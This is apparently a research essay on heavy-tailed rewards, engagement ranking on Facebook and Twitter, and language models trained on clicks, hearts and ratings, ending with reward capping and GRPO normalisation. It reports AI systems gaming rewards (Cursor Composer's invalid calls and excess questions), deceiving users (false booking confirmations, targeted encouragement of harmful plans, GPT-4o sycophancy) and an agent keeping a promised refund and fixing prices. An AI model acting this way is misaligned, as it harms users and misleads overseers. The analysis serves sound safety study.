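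Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that readers would think Facebook had singled out anger, when "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" had the same weight. The Cato Institute adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Both objections are fair. Merrill and Oremus themselves cite weekly totals of 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry reactions. At the original weights, these would be worth 63 billion, 55 billion and 2.1 billion points, so anger supplied less than 2% of the points from the three. Comments, at up to 30 points each, probably did far more to spread divisive posts. (Techdirt makes a mistake of its own when it writes that Facebook reduced only the angry reaction to four points in 2018. Merrill and Oremus report that the cut applied to every reaction, and Metz quotes a note from December 2019 when all of them still had equal weight.)

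Even if angry reactions supply only a small share of all points, they can supply most of a particular post's score. If a post gets 100 likes and 1,000 angry reactions, anger supplies 98% of its points. Facebook cut every reaction to 1.5 points in 2020, and that September it reduced "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2. Its data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while activity on the site stayed the same. The other changes may have contributed to these results.

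It's hard to say which pattern the angry reaction fits. Counting it must have increased overall engagement only slightly, since Facebook detected no loss when it stopped. But nobody has reported how unevenly the points were spread across posts, and according to Facebook's research, political figures were deliberately exploiting the reaction. The same data are missing for the trick of commenting "." or "yes". Each such comment earned 15 points and took almost no effort, so an organized group could have raised one post's score enormously, or many people could have raised many posts' scores slightly.

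### Scores of a billion

Facebook calculated a score for every post in every user's feed and put the highest-scoring posts first. In 2019, one of its data scientists discovered that the scores had no upper limit. According to Merrill and Oremus, the average post got a few hundred points, but a few posts got as many as a billion.

The discovery mattered because Facebook limited harmful posts by cutting their scores, often by half. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* gives a range of 50 to 90%. Such a cut pushed an ordinary post far down the feed, but a post that scored a billion still had 500 million after its score was halved, so the most extreme posts stayed on top. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote.

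The cut that would have worked depends on the score of the best competing post in the same feed:

| Best competing post | Cut needed from a billion points | Number of halvings | Number of 90% cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 10 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 99.999% | 17 | 5 |
| 300 (about average) | 99.99997% | 22 | 7 |

Cutting a post's score by a percentage demotes it more effectively when scores have light tails. Suppose a post competes with a thousand others and has a score that only one in a thousand would exceed. Halving that score moves the post from about first place to about thirty-second if scores follow an exponential distribution, but only to about second if they follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.

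The scores were certainly not exponentially distributed, because an exponential with an average of 300 would give a score of a billion or more with a probability of e^(−3,300,000). A power law is possible. Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) says the system scored more than a thousand posts a day for each of more than two billion people, or about two trillion scores a day. At that volume, a Pareto distribution with an average of 300 would produce such a score about once every three weeks if α = 2, and about 60 times a day if α = 1.5. One reported maximum can't determine α, and a software fault could also explain it.

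Almost all of those billion points must be error rather than true value. One post might be worth a thousand times the average to someone, for instance if it offered a job or warned of a flood, but hardly three million times. The score is also a clear case of a rare extreme, far beyond the 500 times the average at which a bounded reward was already behaving much as the theorems describe.

The extremes probably came from Facebook's formula rather than from what its users did. One person's like, reaction, event reply and long comment add up to 51 points, so even a score in the hundreds requires multipliers, other people's expected reactions or a different scale. One publicly known multiplier gave live videos up to 600 times the normal weight, because Facebook wanted people to stream live video. This would turn 300 points into 180,000, and further factors that multiply to about 5,600 would bring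 the score to a billion. Designers who multiply signals together like this may take a long time to notice the resulting heavy tail, and at Facebook it took until 2019.

According to an internal document, the live-video multiplier also caused "ultra-rapid virality for several low quality viral videos". After the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Facebook capped the multiplier at 60. An otherwise average live video would then score 18,000 instead of 180,000, still more than most ordinary posts. Because the document describes several videos rather than a general decline in quality, this also looks like a case of rare extremes, and one that could recur with any live video.

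Ranking limited the harm, because a feed has only one top place. A post with a billion points ranked no higher than if it had scored slightly more than its closest competitor. Rewards in reinforcement learning have no such limit. If Facebook had trained a policy on these scores, one such post would have influenced the policy as much as three million ordinary ones.

### Experiments on Twitter, X and Bluesky

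Leaked documents can show that a ranking had bad effects, but they seldom show how large those effects were compared with a feed that doesn't optimize anything. To measure this difference, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each one came from. The table gives the differences between the two feeds, in standard deviations (SD).

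| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's happiness after the tweet | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

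Twitter's own tests had shown that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site. By users' stated preferences, it did slightly better than showing the latest tweets overall, but worse for political tweets. These differences are moderate. If ratings were normally distributed, a gap of 0.47 SD in anger would mean that a random tweet from the engagement feed was angrier than a random recent one 63% of the time.

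The fall for political tweets is evidence against one explanation. Heavy-tailed error that is independent of true value can't push true value below its starting level, so error and value were probably related here: the anger that made people respond was also what they disliked. (This treats the latest tweets as the base policy and users' stated wishes as true value, and neither match is perfect.)

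The study's design could not have detected rare, severe harms. Readers answered yes, indifferent or no, which Milli and colleagues scored as 1, 0 or −1, so a tweet that ruined someone's week scored the same as a dull one that also got a "no". The researchers also warn that a few striking tweets may affect people more than an average suggests.

A third feed consisted of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but hostility fell mainly because the feed left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Optimizing stated wishes could therefore reinforce people's existing views, so these wishes are also only a proxy.

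*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) comes closer to testing for concentration. The audit sorted tweets into bands by engagement per view, then measured how much the ranking raised or lowered their visibility. Tweets with no likes lost 88% of their visibility. When tweets were sorted by how often people quoted them, visibility rose by about 110% in each of ten successive bands, but by only 34% in the eleventh. Retweets followed a similar pattern. If a few extremely engaging tweets had caused the gain, it should have been largest near the top. This is indirect evidence for a broad shift, though, because the audit used engagement across the whole platform rather than the score Twitter used for each user.

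More recent work has looked at X (formerly Twitter) and Bluesky. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a 2026 audit, found that X's ranking amplified engaging content that conflicted with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. It suggests a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to, and the ranking learns from the replies and shows them more such posts. Facebook's points for comments had the same weakness. The data fit the feedback loop explanation, but nobody has yet tested it with an experiment.

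Bluesky lets outsiders write their own ranking algorithms, so researchers could run a randomized experiment there. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports on 2,000 American users randomly assigned to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Compared with a feed of the latest posts, a feed ranked by predicted engagement contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Yet users did not post, like or share significantly more during the eight weeks, so choosing posts with higher predicted engagement did not measurably raise actual engagement in that time.

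The third feed gave less prominence to people who post constantly and to posts likely to be toxic. After the election, its users reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. William Brady, who led the study, says a few extreme users write a disproportionate share of toxic posts. Even so, each of those posts may add only a little error. An increase of 37 to 80% in whole categories of content is a broad shift.

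### What engagement ranking did well

Engagement metrics became popular because they usually improved on what came before. In its early years, YouTube recommended the same trending videos to everyone, and few people watched them. Personalized recommendations now bring in more viewing than subscriptions or searches. They can also bring viewers to a linear algebra lecture that would never make a list of the most popular videos. Ranking by watch time, itself an engagement metric, helped undo the damage from ranking by clicks.

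Facebook's staff made a similar case in a 2018 internal presentation, which Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin quote in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*. They answered the question "Is Ranking Good?" with "Probably", because so many experiments had demonstrated its value. The 2018 metric also had some of its intended effect, since users found posts from close connections more meaningful and Facebook found them more trustworthy. Milli and colleagues' small positive result for tweets overall also suggests that ranking has value, and it doesn't depend on engagement as the measure of success.

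Much of the other evidence does. People who watch more may be getting more value or may just find it harder to stop, and an experiment that counts minutes can't distinguish the two. According to Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users*, an internal note acknowledged that ranking increased screen time but warned that it could favour problematic posts whenever those were more engaging. Facebook's parent company, Meta, still predicts engagement, but it also asks people whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict what else they will find worthwhile.

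Removing several of the exploits did little or no harm to engagement. Activity on Facebook did not change when the company stopped giving weight to the angry reaction, and watch time on YouTube rose when the site demoted tabloid videos. If a heavy-tailed exploit had been supplying most of the engagement, removing it would have caused an obvious drop. But companies are more likely to make changes that do them little harm. When Facebook's integrity team proposed reducing the credit for reshare chains on all topics, Mark Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but, according to the team's leader, would not launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions.

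## Language models trained on user reactions, clicks and sales

Companies now train some language models on the same kinds of outcome as recommenders, including clicks, emoji reactions and accepted suggestions. Unlike a recommender, which can only show people existing material, a language model writes its own.

Coding tools have the shortest published training cycles. The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests the next edit, which the programmer can accept with one key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training Tab on which suggestions people accept. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent.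 A language model suggests searches on Taobao's homepage, and *AIGQ* (2026) reports daily training on how often people click those suggestions.

Meta has published three cases. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write ads that get more clicks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's general chatbot to attract "love" reactions, the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025).

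| System | Outcome used in training | Range for one interaction | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Suggestion accepted or rejected | −0.25 to 0.75 in a simplified version | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor Composer | Edits and users' responses | Not published | As often as every five hours |
| Taobao search suggestions | Clicks | Click or no click | Daily |
| Facebook advertisements | Clicks on past advertisements | Click or no click | One round of training |
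| Meta's chatbot | Hearts | Heart or no heart | Two trained versions, tested live |
| Meta's characters | Mostly paid annotators' choices; user reactions help select examples | Reaction or no reaction | Eight versions in nine months |
| GPT-4o | Thumbs up or down, among other rewards | Up or down | One update, withdrawn within days |

Few companies publish their rewards, so there are probably other cases. None of these systems is rewarded in money. Jiang and colleagues explain that advertisers usually care mainly about purchases, but purchases are so rare that the purchase rate is much noisier than the click rate.

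Even when the reward is bounded, the error can be very large if the maximum reward is hundreds of times the average, or if the true value is extremely negative while the reward is ordinary.

### Clicks on advertisements and search suggestions

Facebook advertisers often run several texts with the same picture, title and target audience. Jiang and colleagues used these sets to build pairs in which only the text differed, and trained a reward model to predict which text had the higher click rate. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model against this reward model, using PPO with a KL penalty. They also penalized length because the model tended to write texts that were too long.

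In a ten-week test with 34,849 American advertisers, those who had the new model got a click rate of about 3.3%, compared with about 3.1% for those whose model only imitated good advertisements. The relative gain was 6.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be small.

At a click rate of 3.1%, even a text that everyone clicked would score only 32 times the average. In the earlier calculation, heavy-tailed error began to matter somewhere between 50 and 500 times the average, so it should matter little here. Jiang and colleagues don't report how the gain was spread across advertisements, whether the new texts were accurate, or whether people who clicked went on to buy. An advertiser has to select each text before it runs, but this is an imperfect safeguard against exaggeration because advertisers also profit from clicks. Advertisers with the new model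 selected more texts, creating 18.5% more variations.

Taobao's results give a better hint about whether a few large orders account for most of the gain. In a thirty-day test of the whole suggestion system, *AIGQ* reports 10.31% more orders and 10.68% more sales by value. The average order grew by about 0.3%, so nearly all of the increase came from additional orders. If a few enormous orders had produced the gain, value would have risen much more than the number of orders. People were also more likely to come back to Taobao within a week, which suggests that they did not mostly regret the additional purchases. However, the system was rewarded for clicks, and one rewarded for sales value might have found different suggestions.

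### Code that programmers accept

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain Tab's reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, then showing it earns

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

on average, so the model should make the suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size, which makes its range wider.

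The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Training mainly removed suggestions that people would have rejected, which is a broad improvement the designers wanted.

Composer acts over longer stretches, and Jackson, Trapani and colleagues found two exploits in its live training. One involved the tool calls that Composer has to make, for example to read a file or run a command. The training system originally threw away examples with invalid calls, so those calls were never penalized. On hard tasks, valid attempts tended to fail, and training made them less likely. Invalid calls on hard tasks therefore became more common, until Cursor began counting them as failures.

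In the other exploit, Composer asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so asking avoided any penalty for bad code. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward limited it, and the share of replies containing edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through its monitoring and changed the reward.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls exploits of tools, logs and tests "environment-level" because they work on the channel that carries the reward. Neither of Composer's exploits had a heavy tail. Each avoided a penalty, so its gain could never exceed that penalty, and the total grew only because the behaviour spread across many tasks. The falling edit rate revealed the problem, which an engineer would not have found by inspecting the largest rewards.

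Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that live training makes exploits more likely but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when the tool stops helping. In artificial tasks, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Cursor found reward hacking when it trained a later version, Composer 2.5, on artificial tasks such as rebuilding a deleted feature. The argument is convincing for faults that programmers notice quickly. After the live training, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages.

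It is weaker for faults that appear later. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Suppose an edit passes review, stays in the code, and a month later deletes a company's customer records. It gets the same reward as any successful edit, but its true value is hugely negative, so the error is very large. Nobody has published how often this happens, and nobody could work it out from the reward data.

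### Hearts, farewells and flattery

Only about one message in 1,000 from Meta's chatbot gets a heart, so a reply that was certain to get one would score 1,000 times the average. That is enough for a yes-or-no reward to act as if it were heavy-tailed. Han and colleagues reduced this range as a side effect of training their reward model on examples chosen so that 10% had hearts. This should put the predicted probability for a typical message near 10%, so the highest possible prediction would be only about ten times the typical one.

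They added the predicted probability of a heart to existing rewards for helpfulness and safety and compared the results on at least a million prompts for each version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so training made the model end conversations. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight repeatedly said goodbye. Both trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions.

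The farewells explain little of the gain. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart as the average message. If this ratio held, raising their share by about two percentage points would have increased hearts by about 2%. The other 26 points must have come from elsewhere, and Han and colleagues found that the model's tone had become more cheerful in general. The increases were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

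Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in the second week. But people who enjoy a chatbot probably both give hearts and come back, so this correlation doesn't show that replies written to attract hearts will make users return.

Nie and colleagues encountered the same problem with Meta's characters. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and good wishes are common. They also tended to give it to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so a model that predicted thumbs-up scored long answers higher than questions. Nie and colleagues concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning, and used them only to help choose examples for the language model to imitate.

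Their main reward model, trained on annotators' choices, also failed once. In the twelfth version, the reward model built from users' conversations preferred the new replies 70.7% of the time, far more than usual, while a second, built from internal conversations, preferred them only 43.7% of the time. When Meta released the version, total engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply. Nie and colleagues now aim for a preference of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning.

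The two Meta cases involve different parts of the error. In the twelfth version, the predicted outcome rose while the actual outcome fell, so the reward model was wrong about engagement. In the hearts case, the actual outcome rose too, so the error was in treating hearts as a measure of quality. A live test of engagement can catch a mistake like the twelfth version's, but the farewells would have passed it.

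In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI believes several changes combined to cause this, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That reward probably favoured agreeable answers and weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The company gives no effect sizes, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

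The update did well in tests on fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results. It completed the release on April 25 and began a full rollback on April 28. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

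A thumbs-up has a fixed size, and the change in tone affected conversations of every kind, so the gain in reward looks like a drift. The harm may instead have been concentrated in a few users. Suppose the flattery led one user in 100,000 to make a disastrous decision. Among 500 million people, that is 5,000 disastrous decisions, but an A/B test with 100,000 users would include about one, and that person might well have given the advice a thumbs-up.

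### When only 2% of users are manipulable

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied harm of this sort with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with ordinary safety training, in four situations where users asked for help with a personal problem, a booking, a risky decision or a political question. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to imitate the conversations in the top sixteenth by rating and avoid those in the bottom sixteenth.

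Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, the tool always failed, and the simulated users disliked hearing about it. The chatbot began telling them that the booking had succeeded, or talking them out of the trip. In conversations about personal problems, users wanted approval for things like drinking, theft or violence, and the chatbot began to give it. It told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that her plan to take medication from work and sell it was "a clever one", and advised her on how to avoid being noticed.

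In the most important experiment, only 2% of the users with personal problems rewarded replies that encouraged harmful plans. The others rated good advice highly. Each user had a short profile, and the profiles of the 2% suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Training taught the model to encourage these users' harmful plans and to give everyone else sensible advice.

The chatbot could target manipulable users even when their profiles did not mention gullibility. In another version, half the users were manipulable and the profiles differed only in favourite colour. The chatbot began encouraging harm among users who liked red but not among those who liked blue, and it did so faster than with the original profiles. When the opening messages were identical and the chatbot had to identify manipulable users from the conversation, it behaved harmfully with 75% of them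 and 20% of the rest.

The manipulable users are rare, but the reward from each of them is ordinary. This distinguishes the case from a heavy tail, as a calculation shows. Suppose a manipulable user rates honest advice 3 and encouragement 9, and the original model would encourage such a user one time in 10,000. A model that always does so gains 6 points in those conversations, at a KL divergence of ln(10,000), or 9.2 nats. Averaged over all users:

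| Share of manipulable users | Rise in average rating | KL divergence in nats | Points gained per nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 9.2 | 0.65 |
| 2% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| 0.01% | 0.0006 | 0.0009 | 0.65 |

Making the group smaller reduces the gain and the KL divergence in the same proportion, whereas under a heavy tail, moving to rarer outcomes reduces the divergence but not the gain. So this exploit cannot produce catastrophic Goodhart in the technical sense, and a KL penalty with β above about 0.65 would mostly prevent it.

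The same calculation explains why the rarity of such users offers so little protection. Whether encouragement is worthwhile under the penalty depends only on the ratings and probabilities within that one conversation, not on how common such users are. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the targeting would disappear with groups smaller than 2%, although they used a different training method, KTO, so the match is only approximate. A very small group does provide fewer examples to learn from, but if manipulated users gave the highest ratings, the 2% could make up almost a third of the top sixteenth by rating.

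True value can fall much further than the ratings rise. Suppose training improves conversations by 0.1 units for 98% of users and harms each of the other 2% by 10 units. Average true value then falls by about 0.1, even though users are more satisfied. If the harm varies widely, with a few people losing their savings or their lives, the error has a heavy upper tail that comes entirely from true value, V. This would not show up in the ratings, which never exceed 10.

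Standard chatbot tests would probably miss it too. When only 2% of users were manipulable, training did not change the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding ordinary safety examples improved such scores but removed little of the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations helped more, but in the booking task the trained model then replaced its obvious lies with subtle discouragement.

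All of these results depend on simulated users whom the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their situations are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works. They argue that a small fraction of real users must give such feedback, which is hard to dispute. It is still unknown how much a real product would harm those users.

### Winning over simulated customers and voters

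El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competition for an audience makes language models less honest. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each task, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the version the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the audience would say about both versions.

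A pitch that won by 11 votes to 9 counted the same as one that won 20 to 0, so no message could receive an outsized reward. El and Zou then had the trained models compete with the originals and used GPT-4o to flag misleading or harmful messages.

| Task and training | Rise in win rate | Misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama, imitation only | 6.3 points | 2.28% → 2.41% |
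| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 5.9 points | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen, imitation only | 0.1 points | 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Elections, Qwen, imitation only | 2.4 points | 5.70% → 6.97% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 points | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 2.4 points | 7.78% → 5.53% |

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% rise in sales with 14% more deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The run with the 6.3% rise in sales had 5.7% more deceptive marketing, and the run with 14% more had a smaller gain in sales.

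El and Zou interpret the results as a trade of honesty for success. The flagged behaviour did become more common in nine of ten comparisons, but most of the success in sales must have had another source. With text feedback, Llama's win rate rose by 5.9 points, while the share of misleading pitches rose by only 0.32 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch turned a certain loss into a win, these pitches would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. For Qwen, misleading pitches increased by more than half, but sales hardly changed. On social media, Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate.

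The result is less reassuring for Qwen's social media posts, where the additional false posts could account for up to two fifths of the gain. But none of these results suggests that a few extreme messages produced most of the gain. The models' writing became more appealing in general, and it also contained some additional falsehoods.

In 925 comparisons, people chose the trained Llama model's product descriptions 56.2% of the time, so the preferences were not just an artefact of the simulation. People might have chosen differently after using the product.

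### Writing replies, running tasks and pursuing profit

A language model can write a misleading product description for a particular customer, whereas a recommender can only show one that someone has already written. In one of El and Zou's examples, the original model's pitch for a smartwatch case did not mention the material. One trained version described "high-quality materials", and the other described soft, flexible silicone, although the product description never mentioned silicone. Each pitch goes only slightly further than the one before, so training could reach an extreme reply by small steps, as it did in the experiment with the word "the".

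Jackson, Trapani and colleagues think that as coding agents work alone for hours, feedback will become rarer but more accurate, because users will judge finished work. If that judgment is still yes or no, the reward remains bounded however long the task lasts. Williams and colleagues found no more harm in conversations of up to ten turns than in those of one or two, but they attribute this to unstable training.

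A reward that adds up money over a long period is different, because reinvestment can turn moderate differences in everyday decisions into huge differences in the final reward. Suppose an agent runs a shop for a year and reinvests everything it earns. If the business grows by 2% a week, it ends the year 2.8 times as large. At 5% a week, it ends 12.6 times as large, and at 10%, 142 times.

A KL penalty restrains such an agent less and less as the period gets longer, because the divergence adds up week by week while the reward compounds. If raising weekly growth from 2% to 5% takes 0.1 nats a week, then over one year the agent uses 5.2 nats and ends with 4.5 times as much money as it would have had at 2%. Over two years, it uses 10.4 nats and ends with 20 times as much. Real markets eventually limit growth, but that limit could be far above the average result.

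Profit can grow through choosing better products or through cheating customers, and the total looks the same either way. So an exploit that gains very little each time, like those in the live systems above, could still add up to an enormous error in a reward based on yearly profit.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested language models on running a simulated vending machine business. Each model started with $500 and had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. The better models usually made a profit, but every model failed in some runs, for example because it misunderstood when a delivery would arrive. Results varied greatly between runs of the same model, so a reward based on final profit would depend heavily on luck.

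In 2026 Andon Labs, the company behind the simulation, reported on a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. The company had told it to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and it agreed with competitors to keep prices high. These tests used existing models, so they don't show what training on the profits would do. But an unpaid refund saves only a few dollars and would never appear among the largest transactions, while an agreement on prices adds a little to every sale.

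## What capping or reshaping the reward changes

Engineers who found a £15,000 order in the imaginary shop's training log would probably cap the rewards, replacing any reward above a chosen limit B with B. Caps and similar transformations reduce the influence of extreme rewards, but they also change what the system is trained to maximize.

### Ways to shrink a large reward

The last column of this table shows how many £30 orders the £15,000 order is worth under each method. The rank row assumes that one conversation in ten ends in a sale and that the median sale is £30.

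| Method | Reward used in training | What happens to a Pareto tail | The £15,000 order, in £30 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | U | It stays | 500 |
| Cap at £100 | min(U, 100) | It stops at £100 | 3.3 |
| Logarithm | ln(1 + U) | It becomes exponential | 2.8 |
| Yes or no | 1 for a sale, 0 otherwise | Only two values remain | 1 |
| Rank | Share of base-policy rewards at or below U | It disappears, as ranks stop at 1 | 1.05 |

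A cap removes any reward beyond the limit, and the loss is largest when the tail is heaviest. If order sizes follow a Pareto distribution with α = 2, a cap at ten times the smallest order removes 5% of revenue from the reward. With α = 1.2, it removes 53%.

Larger sales still earn more reward under the logarithm, but each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. A guaranteed £100 sale scores 50 times as much as a 1% chance of a £10,000 sale, although both bring in £100 on average. If U is Pareto with index α, its logarithm has an exponential tail with rate α, which is only just light, and no best policy exists once β falls to 1/α.

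A yes-or-no reward doesn't measure the size of a sale, so an assistant could score well by selling everyone a £1 cable. Ranking the rewards keeps their order but discards the distances between them.

Robust averages work on groups of rewards instead of single ones. One version, the median of means, splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. This removes the effect of anything that happens in fewer than half of the blocks. With 100 conversations per block, that excludes any event that occurs in fewer than about 0.7% of conversations, such as a £15,000 order. A plain median would be useless to the shop because nine in ten customers buy nothing, so the median sale after almost any reply is £0.

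These averages mainly protect against random error. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2021) added noise with a tail index of 1.1 to the rewards in a simple driving task. An agent with an adaptive cap soon found a near-optimal policy, while agents with a fixed cap or no cap got stuck on worse ones. The noise was random, so no action could exploit it. But a median would not filter out an exploit that the policy uses in most conversations.

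Kwa and colleagues point out that squashing the average reward, instead of each reward, doesn't help. The score levels off once the average is high, so raising the average from a thousand to a million hardly improves it. The policy can then improve only by reducing the KL penalty, which it can do by making its exploit rarer and larger.

### Where to put the cap

A low enough cap can raise true value because it creates ties among the replies that reach it. Under very hard optimization (a weak KL penalty, or best-of-n with a huge n), the policy ends up choosing among these replies. If it breaks ties at random, it produces them in the same proportions as the base policy did. The next table uses the earlier example, with V standard normal and the error an independent Pareto with α = 2.

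| Cap on U | Base-policy replies that reach it | Average V under very hard optimization |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.02 |
| None | – | 0 |

A cap of 3 therefore preserves most of a standard deviation of improvement that unlimited optimization would lose. Replacing the reward with its logarithm or rank doesn't have this effect on best-of-n, because the replies stay in the same order and the same one is selected.

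The best cap here is only 1.5 times the average reward. A cap chosen just to remove absurd values would be far higher. In the shop, where average spending is £3, a cap of £1,500 is 500 times the average, and a reward capped that high behaves much like a heavy-tailed one. Finding the best cap also requires knowing how V and the error are distributed, and designers usually don't know this.

### Normalizing within a group

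Many developers of language models already limit extreme rewards, perhaps without intending to. A common training method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, samples several responses to the same prompt and scores each one against the others:

score = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

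In a group of n, the scores add up to zero and their squares add up to n. If one response scores A, the others add up to −A, so their squares add up to at least A²/(n − 1). Then A² + A²/(n − 1) cannot exceed n, so A cannot exceed √(n − 1). For a group of 16 the limit is 3.87, however large the raw reward. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) gives a limit of (n − 1)/√n, or 3.75 for a group of 16, for software that uses the sample standard deviation. It also notes that some software pools every step of several long attempts into one group. With 200 steps, the limit rises to 14.

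The construction behind catastrophic Goodhart no longer works when rewards are normalized within groups, because it relies on rewards growing as fast as they become rare. In the example with a threshold of a million, the exploit occurred once in 100,000 cases and added 20 to the average reward. After normalization in groups of 16, the exploit adds at most 0.00004 to the average score, and a rarer, larger exploit would add even less.

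The outlier still distorts the scores within its own group. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that as one reward grows, the differences between all the other scores shrink towards zero. If fifteen replies earn between £0 and £60 and the sixteenth earns £15,000, the sixteenth scores 3.87 and the rest about −0.26 each. The £60 reply scores less than 0.02 above the £0 reply, so the model learns almost nothing from the difference between them.

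Replacing the group average with a robust one doesn't solve this. Li and colleagues show that the huge reward then either gets an unlimited score or, if the scale grows to contain it, still flattens the others. They therefore also pass each reward's distance u from the robust average through

u / √(1 + (u/κ)²),

which barely changes small distances and never exceeds κ. With κ = 10, a distance of 2 becomes 1.96 and a distance of a million becomes 10. In their experiments on mathematics, summarization and tool use, the full method, which also makes a second part of the training update more robust, did better than the standard one.

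### What normalized training optimizes

Normalization changes the objective, which is easiest to see with yes-or-no rewards. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that ordinary training maximizes the average success probability p, while GRPO with large groups maximizes roughly the average of

2 · arcsin(√p).

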